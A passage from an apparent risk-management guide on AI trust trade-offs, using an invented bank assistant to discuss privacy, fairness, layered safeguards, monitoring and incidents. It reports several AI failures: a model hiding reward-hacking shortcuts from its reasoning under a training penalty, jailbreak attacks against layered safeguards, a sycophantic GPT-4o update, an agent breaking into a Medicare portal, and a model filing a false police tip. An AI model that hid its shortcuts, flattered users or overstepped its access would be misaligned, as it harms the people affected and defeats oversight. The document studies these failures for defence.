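Deniz and colleagues also compared two generations of seven model families and report that the privacy score fell in five. Their table shows six declines, but one is only 0.2 points. The largest decline was from GPT-4o to GPT-5, where the privacy score fell by 21.7 points while the overall score rose by 3.8.

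That loss is less alarming than it looks. The "GPT-5" in the study is GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, so the two models differ in size as well as generation. Nearly all of the drop (21.6 points) also comes from one test, which measures whether a model reveals email addresses that appear in a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. On the other privacy tests, the two models score about the same. A model might also guess some of the addresses, since companies often build them from employees' names. The test has little bearing on whether the bank's assistant would reveal a customer's balance.

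Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can sharply reduce robustness. In the study, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9 on adversarial robustness, but a version distilled from DeepSeek R1 scored 2.6. Its over-refusal score hardly changed. Deniz and colleagues attribute the drop to training the small model only on the larger model's text, so that it never received corrections on its own text. A different distillation method that includes such corrections lowered the same Llama model's robustness much less.

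However, the size of the drop is suspicious, because random guessing would score at least 33 on questions with only two or three possible answers. A score of 2.6 suggests that most replies contained no usable answer. The researchers cut off replies at 2,048 tokens, which may have stopped a model that reasons at length before it answered. Such a drop isn't inevitable, since a distilled version of Qwen3 8B scored 65.6. If the bank's supplier offers a cheaper distilled model, the bank should repeat all its tests, including those for risks that the change seems unlikely to affect.

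### Over-refusal as a cost

The bank's register has no limit on over-refusal, so a team could meet most of its limits with an assistant that refuses nearly everything. The bank can account for refusals by giving them a cost. In the earlier example, a model that resisted attacks better saved the bank $4,500 a month in forbidden waivers. If each wrongly refused customer goes to staff at a cost of $5, the saving disappears once the new model refuses 900 more harmless requests a month. That is 0.09% of the assistant's million conversations, and a test with a few hundred cases would miss so small a change.

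The bank should therefore add a sixth limit, perhaps 1 wrongful refusal in 1,000 harmless conversations. This is achievable, since Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse about half that share of real traffic.

Public over-refusal scores are a poor guide to what customers will experience, because they depend heavily on which harmless requests the testers choose. In one of the tests that Deniz and colleagues used, GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, declined about 4% of clearly harmless prompts. In another, whose prompts are harmless but resemble dangerous ones, it declined about 85%. Most of the bank's customers ask clearly harmless questions, but a customer who has just lost money to a fraudster may write something that looks dangerous, for example by pasting in the scam message and asking how it worked. The bank should test such requests separately, because these customers need help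 urgently and an average over all conversations would hide how often they are refused.

### Experiments that change one control at a time

An experiment that changes only the training method gives better evidence of causation than a comparison between finished models. *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI* (Kemmerzell and Schreiner, 2024) reports such experiments on four datasets, using image classifiers that predict a person's gender.

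| Training method | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Privacy | Explainability, fairness and accuracy |
| Fairness training | Fairness, but only in the most biased models | In the other models, explainability, robustness and fairness itself |
| Data augmentation, which adds more varied images | Robustness, explainability and accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |
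| Local gradient alignment, which makes explanations more stable | Explainability and robustness | Fairness, privacy and accuracy |

Differential privacy lowered accuracy by up to 33 percentage points in some configurations, according to Stanford HAI. Fairness training often made fairness worse, so the bank should check that a control reduces the risk it targets before looking for side effects.

*Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Wasif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model by exchanging updates to it instead of their records. It measures fairness by how evenly the model performs across organisations, not across groups of people. Stanford HAI reports that stronger privacy protection lowered accuracy on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease by 14.8 percentage points and increased missed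 diagnoses at hospitals with less data by 21.4%.

Differential privacy harms smaller groups more because it adds the same amount of noise however little data a group contributes. Suppose a training batch has 900 messages in standard English and 100 in a dialect, and the noise is typically as large as the contribution of 50 messages. The noise is then about 6% of the standard-English contribution but 50% of the dialect contribution. Although the same privacy rule applies to every message, the model learns the dialect much less reliably than standard English.

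Fairness measures can also weaken privacy. When Wasif and colleagues gave more weight to the organisations the model served worst, the measured leakage of training data generally increased. Stanford HAI reports that encrypting the updates instead of adding noise kept fairness steadier but needed two to three times as much computing power. Encryption isn't a full substitute for noise, though, because it protects the updates during training but doesn't stop the finished model from revealing what it memorised.

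The figures from these two studies don't apply to the bank's assistant, because the classifiers were small, each input had one right answer, and the hospitals were simulated. Wasif and colleagues had 4,320 scans and by default simulated 50 participants, which leaves at most about 86 scans each. The direction of the effect is probably the same for a language model trained with differential privacy, since dialects and rare languages also contribute little text. A bank that never trains a model on its customers' records doesn't need to use differential privacy itself. It only has to ask whether its supplier used differential privacy and, if so, test dialects more thoroughly.

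Stanford HAI cites one study of language models, by Cecchini and colleagues (2024), which scored 11 models. Some that performed well on altered inputs, such as Mistral 7B, were among the worst at avoiding toxic text. This study is old, and it also only compares models with one another.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, which made reward hacking harder to see. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without doing the job.

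According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the use of hacking-related terms fell by 61% during the run. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.

If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number missing from the model's reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. The number mentioned in it fell from 89 to 80, so someone who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts.

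This was one small training run, not part of any production model. However, in a comparable Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the first run.

The bank can't train its rented model, but it could make a similar mistake with an instruction. If it told the assistant never to mention a customer's dialect in its reasoning, the logs would look fairer even if the assistant kept refusing customers who write in dialect more often than others. The bank should judge fairness by the assistant's decisions and not restrict what its reasoning mentions, so that the reasoning can still be of some help in finding out what went wrong.

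### Fairness tests and sensitive data

To find out whether the assistant treats ethnic groups differently, the bank has to know which group each customer belongs to, but privacy law restricts this data. The GDPR generally forbids organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, health or religion unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. US lending rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race or national origin, except to test their own compliance. The EU's AI Act allows some use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions, but the bank's assistant is not high-risk. The bank's lawyers would have to confirm what data it may collect.

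The bank can avoid much of the conflict by testing with invented customers. Testers choose the dialect of each request in the matched pairs, so they know each customer's group without asking anyone. But these tests can't show how real customers write or how many of them the assistant fails.

To do that, the bank can ask customers to volunteer the information. It needs about 1,140 qualifying customers per group, as calculated earlier. If 10% of the 3,000 qualifying customers who write in a dialect or as second-language speakers agree each month, it will have enough after about four months. A small team can store the answers separately from the customers' accounts and delete the answers after the analysis. Volunteers may differ from other customers, so the result is only an estimate.

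Guessing each customer's group from a name or address is quicker, but wrong guesses make any gap look smaller. Suppose the bank correctly labels 80% of the 3,000 customers in this group and 90% of the 9,000 others. If the true wrongful refusal rates are 5% and 2%, the bank will measure them as about 4.2% and 2.2% using its guessed labels. The 3-point gap then looks like just under 2 points, so the assistant appears to meet the bank's limit. Guessing can also intrude on privacy, because the bank then holds a record of each customer's presumed ethnicity that the customer never gave and can't easily correct.

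### Misuse monitoring and the deletion of logs

Data minimisation means keeping only the personal data that a purpose requires, and only for as long as it requires. The GDPR requires this but sets no fixed period for keeping chat logs. Deleting conversations after 30 days limits the damage from a leak, but it also helps a patient fraudster. If a bank blocks an account after a second fraud flag but deletes each flag with its conversation, someone who tries once every five weeks will never have two flags on record.

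The bank can keep the flag and delete the conversation. A flag needs only the account number, the date and the rule that the request seemed to break. The two-stage filter described earlier flags about 345 conversations a month, so a year's flags come to about 4,100 short records, compared with 12 million conversations. About 250 of each month's flags are false, so the bank should delete a flag as soon as an employee has cleared the customer, to avoid building up a list of mostly innocent suspects.

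Under this compromise, if the bank discovers in June that a new trick has worked since March, it can no longer search the spring's conversations for earlier cases. It can still find the money it lost by checking its waiver records, which it keeps for longer, against the fee policy. But it can't find other harm, such as a misleading letter, that left no such record. The bank should decide which past events it would need to investigate and keep the few fields that would reveal them.

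### Minimum scores first, then weights

When no option is best on every risk, the bank has to choose, and a simple weighted average can hide an unacceptable weakness. A better method has three steps:

1. Fix a minimum score for each risk before seeing the results.
2. Discard every option that falls below any minimum.
3. Weigh the remaining scores by how much each risk matters to this use.

The scores of three models from Deniz and colleagues show why the order matters. Each of the last two columns weights one score at 80% and the other two at 10% each.

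| Model | Privacy | Jailbreak resistance | Hallucination | Total, 80% on privacy | Total, 80% on jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.1 | 51.4 | 77.5 | 85.8 | 58.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 ("Claude-4.5" in the study) | 78.7 | 98.5 | 80.8 | 80.9 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.4 | 99.5 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 91.6 |

For GPT-4o, the first total is 0.8 × 91.1 + 0.1 × 51.4 + 0.1 × 77.5 = 85.8. GPT-4o comes first when privacy has most of the weight and last when jailbreak resistance does. In the latter case, Qwen3.5-27B comes a close second despite its very low privacy score. If jailbreak resistance and hallucination split the rest equally, GPT-4o leads only when privacy has more than about 67% of the weight. A manager who already prefers one model can therefore choose weights that favour it.

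With a minimum of 70 on each score, GPT-4o fails on jailbreak resistance and Qwen3.5-27B fails on privacy. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 passes, however the scores are weighted. The minimums can be manipulated too, so the bank has to justify them as it justified the limits in its register. If it had set the privacy minimum at 80, no model would have passed. It would then have to look at other models, add a control outside the model, or narrow what the assistant does, because lowering the minimum to admit a preferred model would defeat its purpose.

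The same problem appears on a larger scale. Deniz and colleagues ranked the 15 best models using six sets of weights, for uses such as healthcare, programming and customer chatbots. Across the six rankings, four models came first at least once, and GPT-4o ranged from first to fourteenth. Several of these models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and the tests were only in English, so the bank should use the method but not rely on the ranking.

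The bank should also check what goes into each score before it debates weights. Leaving out the Enron test changes the privacy scores to 89.4 for GPT-4o, 89.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60.5 for Qwen3.5-27B. Claude Haiku 4.5 then comes first even with 80% of the weight on privacy, by 89.4 to 84.4. An average can also hide a weakness. GPT-4o's jailbreak score of 51.4 combines 84.2 on a set of known jailbreaks with 5.0 on a test in which another model keeps rewriting its attack. An attacker will use whatever works, so the bank should apply its minimum to the lower figure.

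## Combining controls in layers

Even a model that meets all the bank's minimum scores will sometimes fail, so the bank adds layered controls around it, arranged so that one can catch what another misses. These controls help less if they fail in the same cases.

### A control for each risk and place

The table gives the main control for each risk category at each intervention point. "D" marks controls the developer applies and "B" those the bank applies.

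| | Measurement | Data | Training objective | Access | Runtime filter | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Matched requests; error rates by group (D, B) | More text in neglected dialects (D); plainer fee policy (B) | Preference training (D). Weak: graders judge one answer at a time | Software, not the model, decides waivers (B) | Almost empty: a filter checks one reply at a time | Reasons for refusals and a way to appeal (B) |
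| Privacy | Planted markers (D, B) | Remove duplicates and personal details (D); keep customer records out of training (B) | Differential privacy (D). No help with retrieved records | Permission check on every record (B) | Scan replies for other people's details (D, B). Weak by itself | Retention terms in the contract (D, B). Weak: hard to verify |
| Robustness | Reworded questions and long conversations (D, B) | Start and end dates on policies (B) | Credit for "I don't know" (D) | Code supplies amounts; fewer topics (B) | Source check; doubtful questions go to staff (B) | Stated accuracy and limits (D, B). Weak: few customers read them |
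| Transparency | Staff try to reconstruct past decisions (B) | Summary of training data (D). Weak: often vague | Almost empty: written reasoning may omit what decided the answer | Log access for auditors and complaints staff (B) | Watermark (D). Weak on short replies | System card (D, B); AI notice and decision records (B) |
| Security and misuse | Red-teaming that adapts to the defences (D, B) | Remove dangerous text (D); check installed components (B) | Refusal training (D). Weak against jailbreaks | Log-in, few tools, caps on waivers (B) | Misuse classifiers (D, B) | Almost empty: attackers ignore usage policies |

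The bank has no control in the training column, but it has one in every row of the access column, where most of its strongest controls are.

Some cells depend on whether a failure is accidental. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) has a similar table of six countermeasures, rated by expert judgement against nine threats. It rates an agent's reasoning trace as strong evidence of errors and unintended drift, but as no evidence against an attacker who controls the component that writes the trace.

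A full row also doesn't mean that all six controls protect against every failure in it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with an insurer's assistant and assumed detection rates. Requests for files that the user isn't allowed to see always get past the model and both its filters. Only a permission check on each document stops them, and it works 98% of the time. Hostile text hidden in documents succeeds 76% of the time against the model and an input filter, because that filter never checks retrieved documents. An output filter reduces this to 42%, and separating untrusted text from the tools reduces it to 4.2%. The bank should therefore count its layers separately for each kind of failure.

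### From reactors to chatbots

Engineers call this approach defence in depth. A nuclear reactor has several physical barriers between its fuel and the public, and its operators also need monitoring and emergency plans in case normal operation fails. The psychologist James Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that an accident happens only when the holes line up. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes the same idea under other names in chemical plants, biosecurity and nuclear weapons design. It recommends both breadth (layers that cover different parts and risks) and depth (several layers for the same risk).

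*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applied Reason's model to AI developers, with layers such as safety culture, red-teaming and information security. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also adopted the model. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compared layers to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which substantially reduce infections when combined, although none works every time. It also warned that layers alone are unlikely to be sufficient. The report's Second Key Update (2025) reported that by November 2025 developers were combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release.

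Both reports called for "independent" layers, and the case for layers depends heavily on that word.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose the bank has three controls against wrong replies, and each misses 10% of them. If the controls fail independently, all three miss the same reply 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, so one wrong reply in 1,000 reaches a customer.

Now suppose that a fifth of each control's failures have a cause that defeats all three at once, such as a language that none of them handles. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Their beta-factor model uses β (beta) for the share of each control's failures that come from such causes. For *n* controls that each miss a share *p*:

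joint miss rate ≈ β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]ⁿ

With β = 0.2, *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 3, this gives 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.05%. About 20 of the 1,000 wrong replies now get through instead of one.

| Number of controls | Independent | β = 10% | β = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 2.00% |

At β = 20%, adding a fourth control barely reduces misses, while halving β with only three controls nearly halves them. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proves a similar result for a layered safety design. Under its assumptions, adding layers cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below the probability of the shared cause. If that probability is 2% and the bank needs a joint miss rate of 1%, it has to reduce the shared cause as well as improve each control.

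Few people have measured β for AI controls. *CivicShield* (2026) proposes a seven-layer design for government chatbots, with layers drawn from five fields, including aviation safety and computational biology, so that they fail differently. It estimates β at 15% or less, based on its own classification of attacks rather than on tests. Even at 15%, the three controls in the example would miss about 1.6%, roughly sixteen times the figure if they failed independently.

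Adding filters increases wrongful blocks, because one filter is enough to stop a harmless request. Three independent filters that each wrongly block 1% together block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the total is closer to 1%. Filters that differ more catch more failures but can also annoy more customers. Even three filters that each wrongly block only 0.05%, like Anthropic's latest classifiers, would together block about 1,500 of the bank's million monthly conversations. That exceeds the limit of 1,000, so the bank can use at most two.

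### Why AI controls fail together

The most obvious shared cause is the model, since a model that checks its own replies may repeat the same misreadings. A different model from the same developer is only partly independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists what two AI components can share: training text, model family, training procedure, the developer's data and testing practices, and the tools and prompts around the model. The bank can rent its checking model from another developer, but both models may still have learned from much of the same web text.

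Relying on a single supplier is also a practical weakness, because one outage or faulty update can disable the assistant and its filter together. Layers can also fail together because of language. If the input filter can't parse Telugu written in Latin letters, the output filter probably can't either, so an error rate measured in English is a poor guide to how well the filters work for a customer who writes that way. The bank needs to test every layer in each language its customers use, and send messages in untested languages to staff.

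Layers can also share a source of information. If a leaflet lists an outdated fee, the assistant can repeat it, and the source checker can miss the error, as can an employee who has nothing else to compare the reply with. The best remedy is a different kind of control, such as code that compares the fee with the live account system.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the methods developers use to make models safe share weaknesses. They rate seven methods against seven general ways of failing. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor share five of these ways of failing. For example, all three may fail if judging an answer is no easier than producing it, or if a model learns to pretend during training. Six of the seven methods are vulnerable to a model that behaves well in training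 and badly in new situations.

Editing a model's internal representations has a different pattern of weaknesses, so Dung and Mai consider it a useful addition even if it isn't the most reliable method. Their ratings are tentative judgements about catastrophic risks from very capable systems, and their text and table are inconsistent for one method, iterated amplification. The more modest lesson for a bank is to count the rented model's safety training as one layer, however many of these methods the developer used.

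### Seven safeguards tested together

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a complete set of layers against attack. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model. One was a guard model, a separate classifier that checks requests and answers. The other six included two probes of the model's activations, a filter for unnatural text and a safety instruction. An automated attacker that knew the defences tried three times to get an answer to each of 100 harmful requests.

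| Safeguards in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model only | 3% | 26% |
| The other six | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard model made no measurable difference to security but more than tripled refusals of harmless requests. The harmless requests resembled the harmful ones, so ordinary customers would be refused less often.

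The six weaker safeguards also show why multiplying separate test results is misleading. Each safeguard let through 65% to 75% of attacks on its own. Multiplying the six rates suggests that 14% would get past all of them combined, but 57% did. Each rate already reflects the requests that the model refuses without any safeguard, so multiplying counts those refusals six times. Counting only the requests that got past every safeguard in separate tests gave a closer estimate of 47%, which was still too low.

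Some requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was used, and this difference accounted for 71% of the correlation among the six safeguards. No two safeguards failed together measurably more often than two runs of the same attack succeeded together without a safeguard. The experiment therefore doesn't show that particular pairs are bad combinations, but it does show that safeguards that look very different can fail on the same requests.

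The guard model was also less dependable than the table suggests. A second automated attacker got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort. If the bank had tested only the first attacker, it might have trusted the 3% figure and removed every other safeguard.

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test on Llama 2, a more cautious model. Together, the seven safeguards stopped all 300 attacks but also blocked all 500 harmless requests. Both models date from 2023, and the study covers only single messages, so its percentages don't predict how a current product will perform. Anthropic's classifiers suggest that combining controls can have far smaller drawbacks when a developer designs and adjusts them as one system.

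### Removing one control at a time

The bank can learn what each control adds by switching it off in a test environment and repeating the test, which researchers call an ablation test. Suppose the bank checks 1,000 wrong replies with a source checker, a second checker from the same model family, and code that compares amounts with the account system, and the three together catch 930.

| Control | Caught by this control alone | Caught by the other two | What it adds |
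|---|---|---|---|
| Source checker | 800 | 910 | 20 |
| Second checker | 780 | 920 | 10 |
| Code that compares amounts | 500 | 830 | 100 |

Although the code scores worst alone, it adds the most because it catches errors that both checkers miss. Each checker adds little because the two mostly duplicate each other, but without both, the system would catch only 500 wrong replies. The bank should therefore also test removing controls in pairs.

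The same data shows how often two controls miss the same wrong replies. The checkers miss 20% and 22% of the 1,000 wrong replies, so if their misses were independent, both would miss about 44 of the same replies. They both miss 170, almost four times as many. The source checker and the code both miss 80, slightly fewer than the 100 expected if their misses were independent.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a related ratio for cases where one model writes software and another checks it. The ratio is the share of flaws the checker misses among those the first model introduced, divided by the share it misses among flaws from elsewhere. The bank can adapt this by having staff write some of the wrong replies. If the source checker misses 30% of the assistant's errors and 15% of those written by staff, the ratio is 2, and the bank should try a checker from another developer.

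The bank has to record every control's result on every test case, even after one control has blocked it. Otherwise it can't see how much the controls overlap. It should count wrongly blocked harmless requests in the same way. Red-teamers should attack the complete system, then attack it again with each important control switched off in turn, adapting their attacks to the remaining controls.

### Complexity, delay, cost and complacency

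Extra layers can interfere with each other. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, seven safeguards tested separately refused a combined 60 of 100 harmless requests. Together, they refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. Some safeguards changed what the model received, which led to refusals that separate tests could not have predicted. A bank can limit this interference by preferring controls that only allow or block something, and by testing the whole system after every change.

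Layers also add delay. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security design, estimates that its text checks would raise the average response time from 300 to 450 milliseconds and cut the number of requests a server can handle by a third. These figures are conceptual and were not measured. The bank can avoid some of the delay by running checks at the same time. Three checks that take 100, 150 and 200 milliseconds add 450 milliseconds in sequence but only 200 in parallel. Running them in parallel takes at least as much computation, because a simple first check can no longer settle a request before the more demanding ones start.

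The objection from cost is stronger, because each new layer has fewer failures left to catch. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) derives these diminishing returns for independent layers, and its model also limits how many alerts human analysts can review. Suppose 1,000 wrong replies a month face independent checks that each catch 90% and cost $5,000 a month:

| Check | Additional wrong replies caught | Cost of each one caught |
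|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | About $6 |
| Second | 90 | About $56 |
| Third | 9 | About $556 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | About $5,556 |

If a wrong reply costs $25, only the first check saves more than it costs. The second is also worthwhile if a wrong reply costs the bank $100, the figure implied by its 95% confidence threshold. A third makes sense only for severe failures, such as leaks of account data. If a single cause could make several checks fail together, the later checks would be worth even less.

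Complacency can make two layers worse than one. Suppose a careful reviewer and a well-maintained filter each miss 10% of failures, or 1% together. Then suppose the reviewer relaxes because the filter exists and misses 60%, while the engineers neglect the filter because a person checks its work, and it misses 20%. Together they now miss 12%, which is more than either control missed alone at its original standard. The bank should therefore set a target for each control and name a person responsible for meeting it.

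These objections are good reasons to use few layers and to choose ones that differ from each other, but they don't justify relying on a single control where the harm is severe, because that control will sometimes fail.

### The bank's layers and what remains

The bank now chooses its full set of controls. Staff hours come from the earlier calculations and are priced at $40 an hour. The costs of computing, testing and software upkeep are new, invented figures.

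| Category | Layers | Cost a month | What remains each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Software applies the fee policy; a waiver button works without the model; staff review every refusal | $4,800 | A gap of 1.5 points in wrongful refusals |
| Privacy | Permission check; only the necessary fields for letters; scan of replies | $3,500 | Usually no leaks, but about 50 if the permission check fails |
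| Robustness | Dated policies; amounts from code; source check and repeated samples; staff answer doubtful questions | $114,000 | 885 wrong answers |
| Transparency | AI notice; software saves the full record before it gives a decision; staff explain decisions from the record | $1,500 | About 5 decisions that staff cannot reconstruct |
| Security and misuse | Few tools; rule check before each waiver; misuse filter; customers confirm letters; daily halt on waivers | $4,700 | About 5 letters that help a fraud; no forbidden waivers unless the rule check fails |

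The total is $128,500 a month, or about 13 cents a conversation. Having staff answer every conversation at $5 each would cost $5 million. Most of the total is the $100,000 for staff to answer 20,000 doubtful questions. The bank has to report these handovers separately from refusals, because counting them as refusals would put it at more than sixteen times its limit on over-refusal. The misuse filter and the scan of replies wrongly stop about 750 conversations a month, which is within that limit.

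The waiver button is a useful layer because it doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the assistant fails to recognise a waiver request from 5% of the qualifying customers who write in a dialect or as second-language speakers, and from 2% of the others. Staff who review refusals can't catch these cases, because the software never recorded a refusal. If half of the affected customers in each group use the button, the rates fall to 2.5% and 1%, and the gap falls from 3 points to 1.5. If only a quarter of those in the first group use it, while half in the second still do, the gap is 2.75 points and exceeds the bank's limit, so the bank must make sure both groups find the button.

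The privacy risk is harder to accept than the average number of leaks suggests. Retrieval picks the wrong record about 100 times a month, and the permission check normally blocks every one. Suppose a programming error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling the check in any month, and the scan of replies then catches half of the leaks. The average is 0.05 leaks a month, far below the limit of one. But if the check failed, about 50 customers' data would reach strangers in a single month. The chief risk officer has to decide whether that is acceptable, and should not sign based on the average alone.

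The remaining security risk has a firmer limit, because the daily halt stops waivers at $20,000 even if an error disables the rule check and a trick spreads online. The halt must run on separate code and keep its own count of waivers, or the same error could disable both controls.

Some causes affect several rows. An error in the log-in software could defeat the permission check, attach waivers to the wrong account and put false entries in the decision records. Three managers would each have accepted a small risk without noticing that all three risks had the same cause. The bank therefore needs another register entry for log-in failures, owned by the chief risk officer. The rented model is another shared dependency, so the bank rents its source checker from a different developer. If the assistant's model becomes unavailable or behaves strangely after an update, the bank can close the chat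 window, and customers can still request a waiver with the button.

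## Monitoring after release and responding to incidents

The bank's estimates of remaining failures, such as 885 wrong answers a month, apply to the assistant at launch. After that, new kinds of customers start using it, some through their own AI agents, and attackers share methods that work. The fee policy changes, and the developer updates the rented model or retires the version the bank tested. The bank should log the date of every known change so that when failures start to rise, staff can see what changed just before.

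### What to record and when to act

The bank sets its triggers before launch because a manager who has to decide during an incident whether it is serious enough to act on will be tempted to wait. The thresholds, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Category | What the bank records | Trigger for a review | Trigger for stopping or reversing something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Weekly matched requests; wrongful refusals among customers who volunteered their group | Only the dialect version fails in 10 or more of 1,000 pairs | A gap above 2 points: staff take over waivers |
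| Privacy | The account number at log-in and on every record fetched | Blocked lookups far above the usual 100 a month, or far below | One record gets past the permission check: record lookups stop |
| Robustness | Faults in sampled conversations, with the model and policy versions | More than 20 faults in a week | More than 25 after an update: the bank returns to the old version |
| Transparency | Waiver decisions without a complete record | More than 10 in a month | More than 20 in a month: waivers stop |
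| Security and misuse | Every tool call, blocked waiver and misuse flag | A sudden rise in blocked waivers | $20,000 of waivers in a day, or any action that isn't on the permitted list |

An unusually low number of blocked lookups can mean that the permission check has stopped working. The check normally blocks about 3.3 wrong lookups a day, so two days without a block would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. If the bank stops lookups at that point, about three customers' data will have reached strangers, compared with 50 if the fault lasts a month. An hourly test in which one invented customer requests another's record would reveal the fault sooner.

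### An alarm for the bank

For faults that code can't recognise, people have to read conversations. Suppose software picks 400 of the day's 33,000 conversations at random, and staff mark any fault, from a confusing explanation to a wrong fee. At launch, 0.5% of conversations have one, so staff should find two a day, or 14 a week. The weekly count will vary by chance. If the faults are independent, the probability of finding *k* of them when the bank expects λ is approximately

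P(*k*) = *e*^−λ × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!

which statisticians call the Poisson distribution. Adding up the probabilities above a threshold gives the chance of an alarm, first with 14 faults expected and then with 28, as when the failure rate doubles:

| Alarm sounds above | False alarms | Chance of catching a doubled rate in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 a year | 93% |
| 22 | 0.9 a year | 85% |
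| 25 | One in about 7 years | 67% |

An alarm that triggers above 25 has about an 89% chance of catching the doubled rate within two weeks. Each week of delay adds about 1,170 faulty conversations. The bank can therefore use a threshold of 20 to start a review, which takes a few hours, and keep 25 for decisions that affect customers.

The weekly alarm often misses smaller increases. If the failure rate rises by half, to 21 expected faults a week, an alarm that sounds above 25 has a 16% chance of catching the rise in any one week and about a 50% chance over four weeks. A second alarm that sounds when the four-week total exceeds 75 would catch it 82% of the time, with a false alarm in about 0.6% of four-week periods.

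Rare failures are even harder to detect. At the bank's limit of 1 wrong answer in 1,000, the weekly sample contains about three wrong answers. If the error rate doubled, an alarm set to go off above seven wrong answers would catch the change in the first week only a fifth of the time. For balances and fees, the bank should use code to check every reply against the account system, and keep the sample for faults that need judgement.

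The calculation also assumes that reviewers stay equally attentive. If the failure rate doubles while bored reviewers start to miss half the faults, they still report 14 a week and the count doesn't trigger an alarm. Planted errors, which the bank already uses to check its reviewers, would reveal the drop in attention. Reviewers should also look for faults with a common cause, such as several replies with the same wrong overdraft fee.

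Staff should also read suspicious conversations, such as those that led to complaints, but count them separately. If they added 100 of these a day to the random sample and 5% had a fault, the weekly count of faults would rise by 35 and set off the alarm every week.

### Three failures of detection

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a trial with a small share of users showed that they liked it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for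 sycophancy and released the update.

The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full return to the old version, which took about 24 hours. This was quick, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The trial had missed the problem because it measured approval, which flattery increases. The bank's satisfaction scores have the same weakness, since they would probably rise if the assistant began granting forbidden waivers.

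Users noticed the flattery, but an agent that works alone may have no user to notice anything. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

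- The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions" of runs.
- OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, another 29 days later. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.
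- The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. But Services Australia didn't know about the security hole for nearly three months, so it couldn't fix it, and someone with worse intentions could have found it too. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, but should have shared its early findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

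The third case did less damage but involved a similar delay. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so the police had little reason to ask who had sent it, and Anthropic took about two months to find and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

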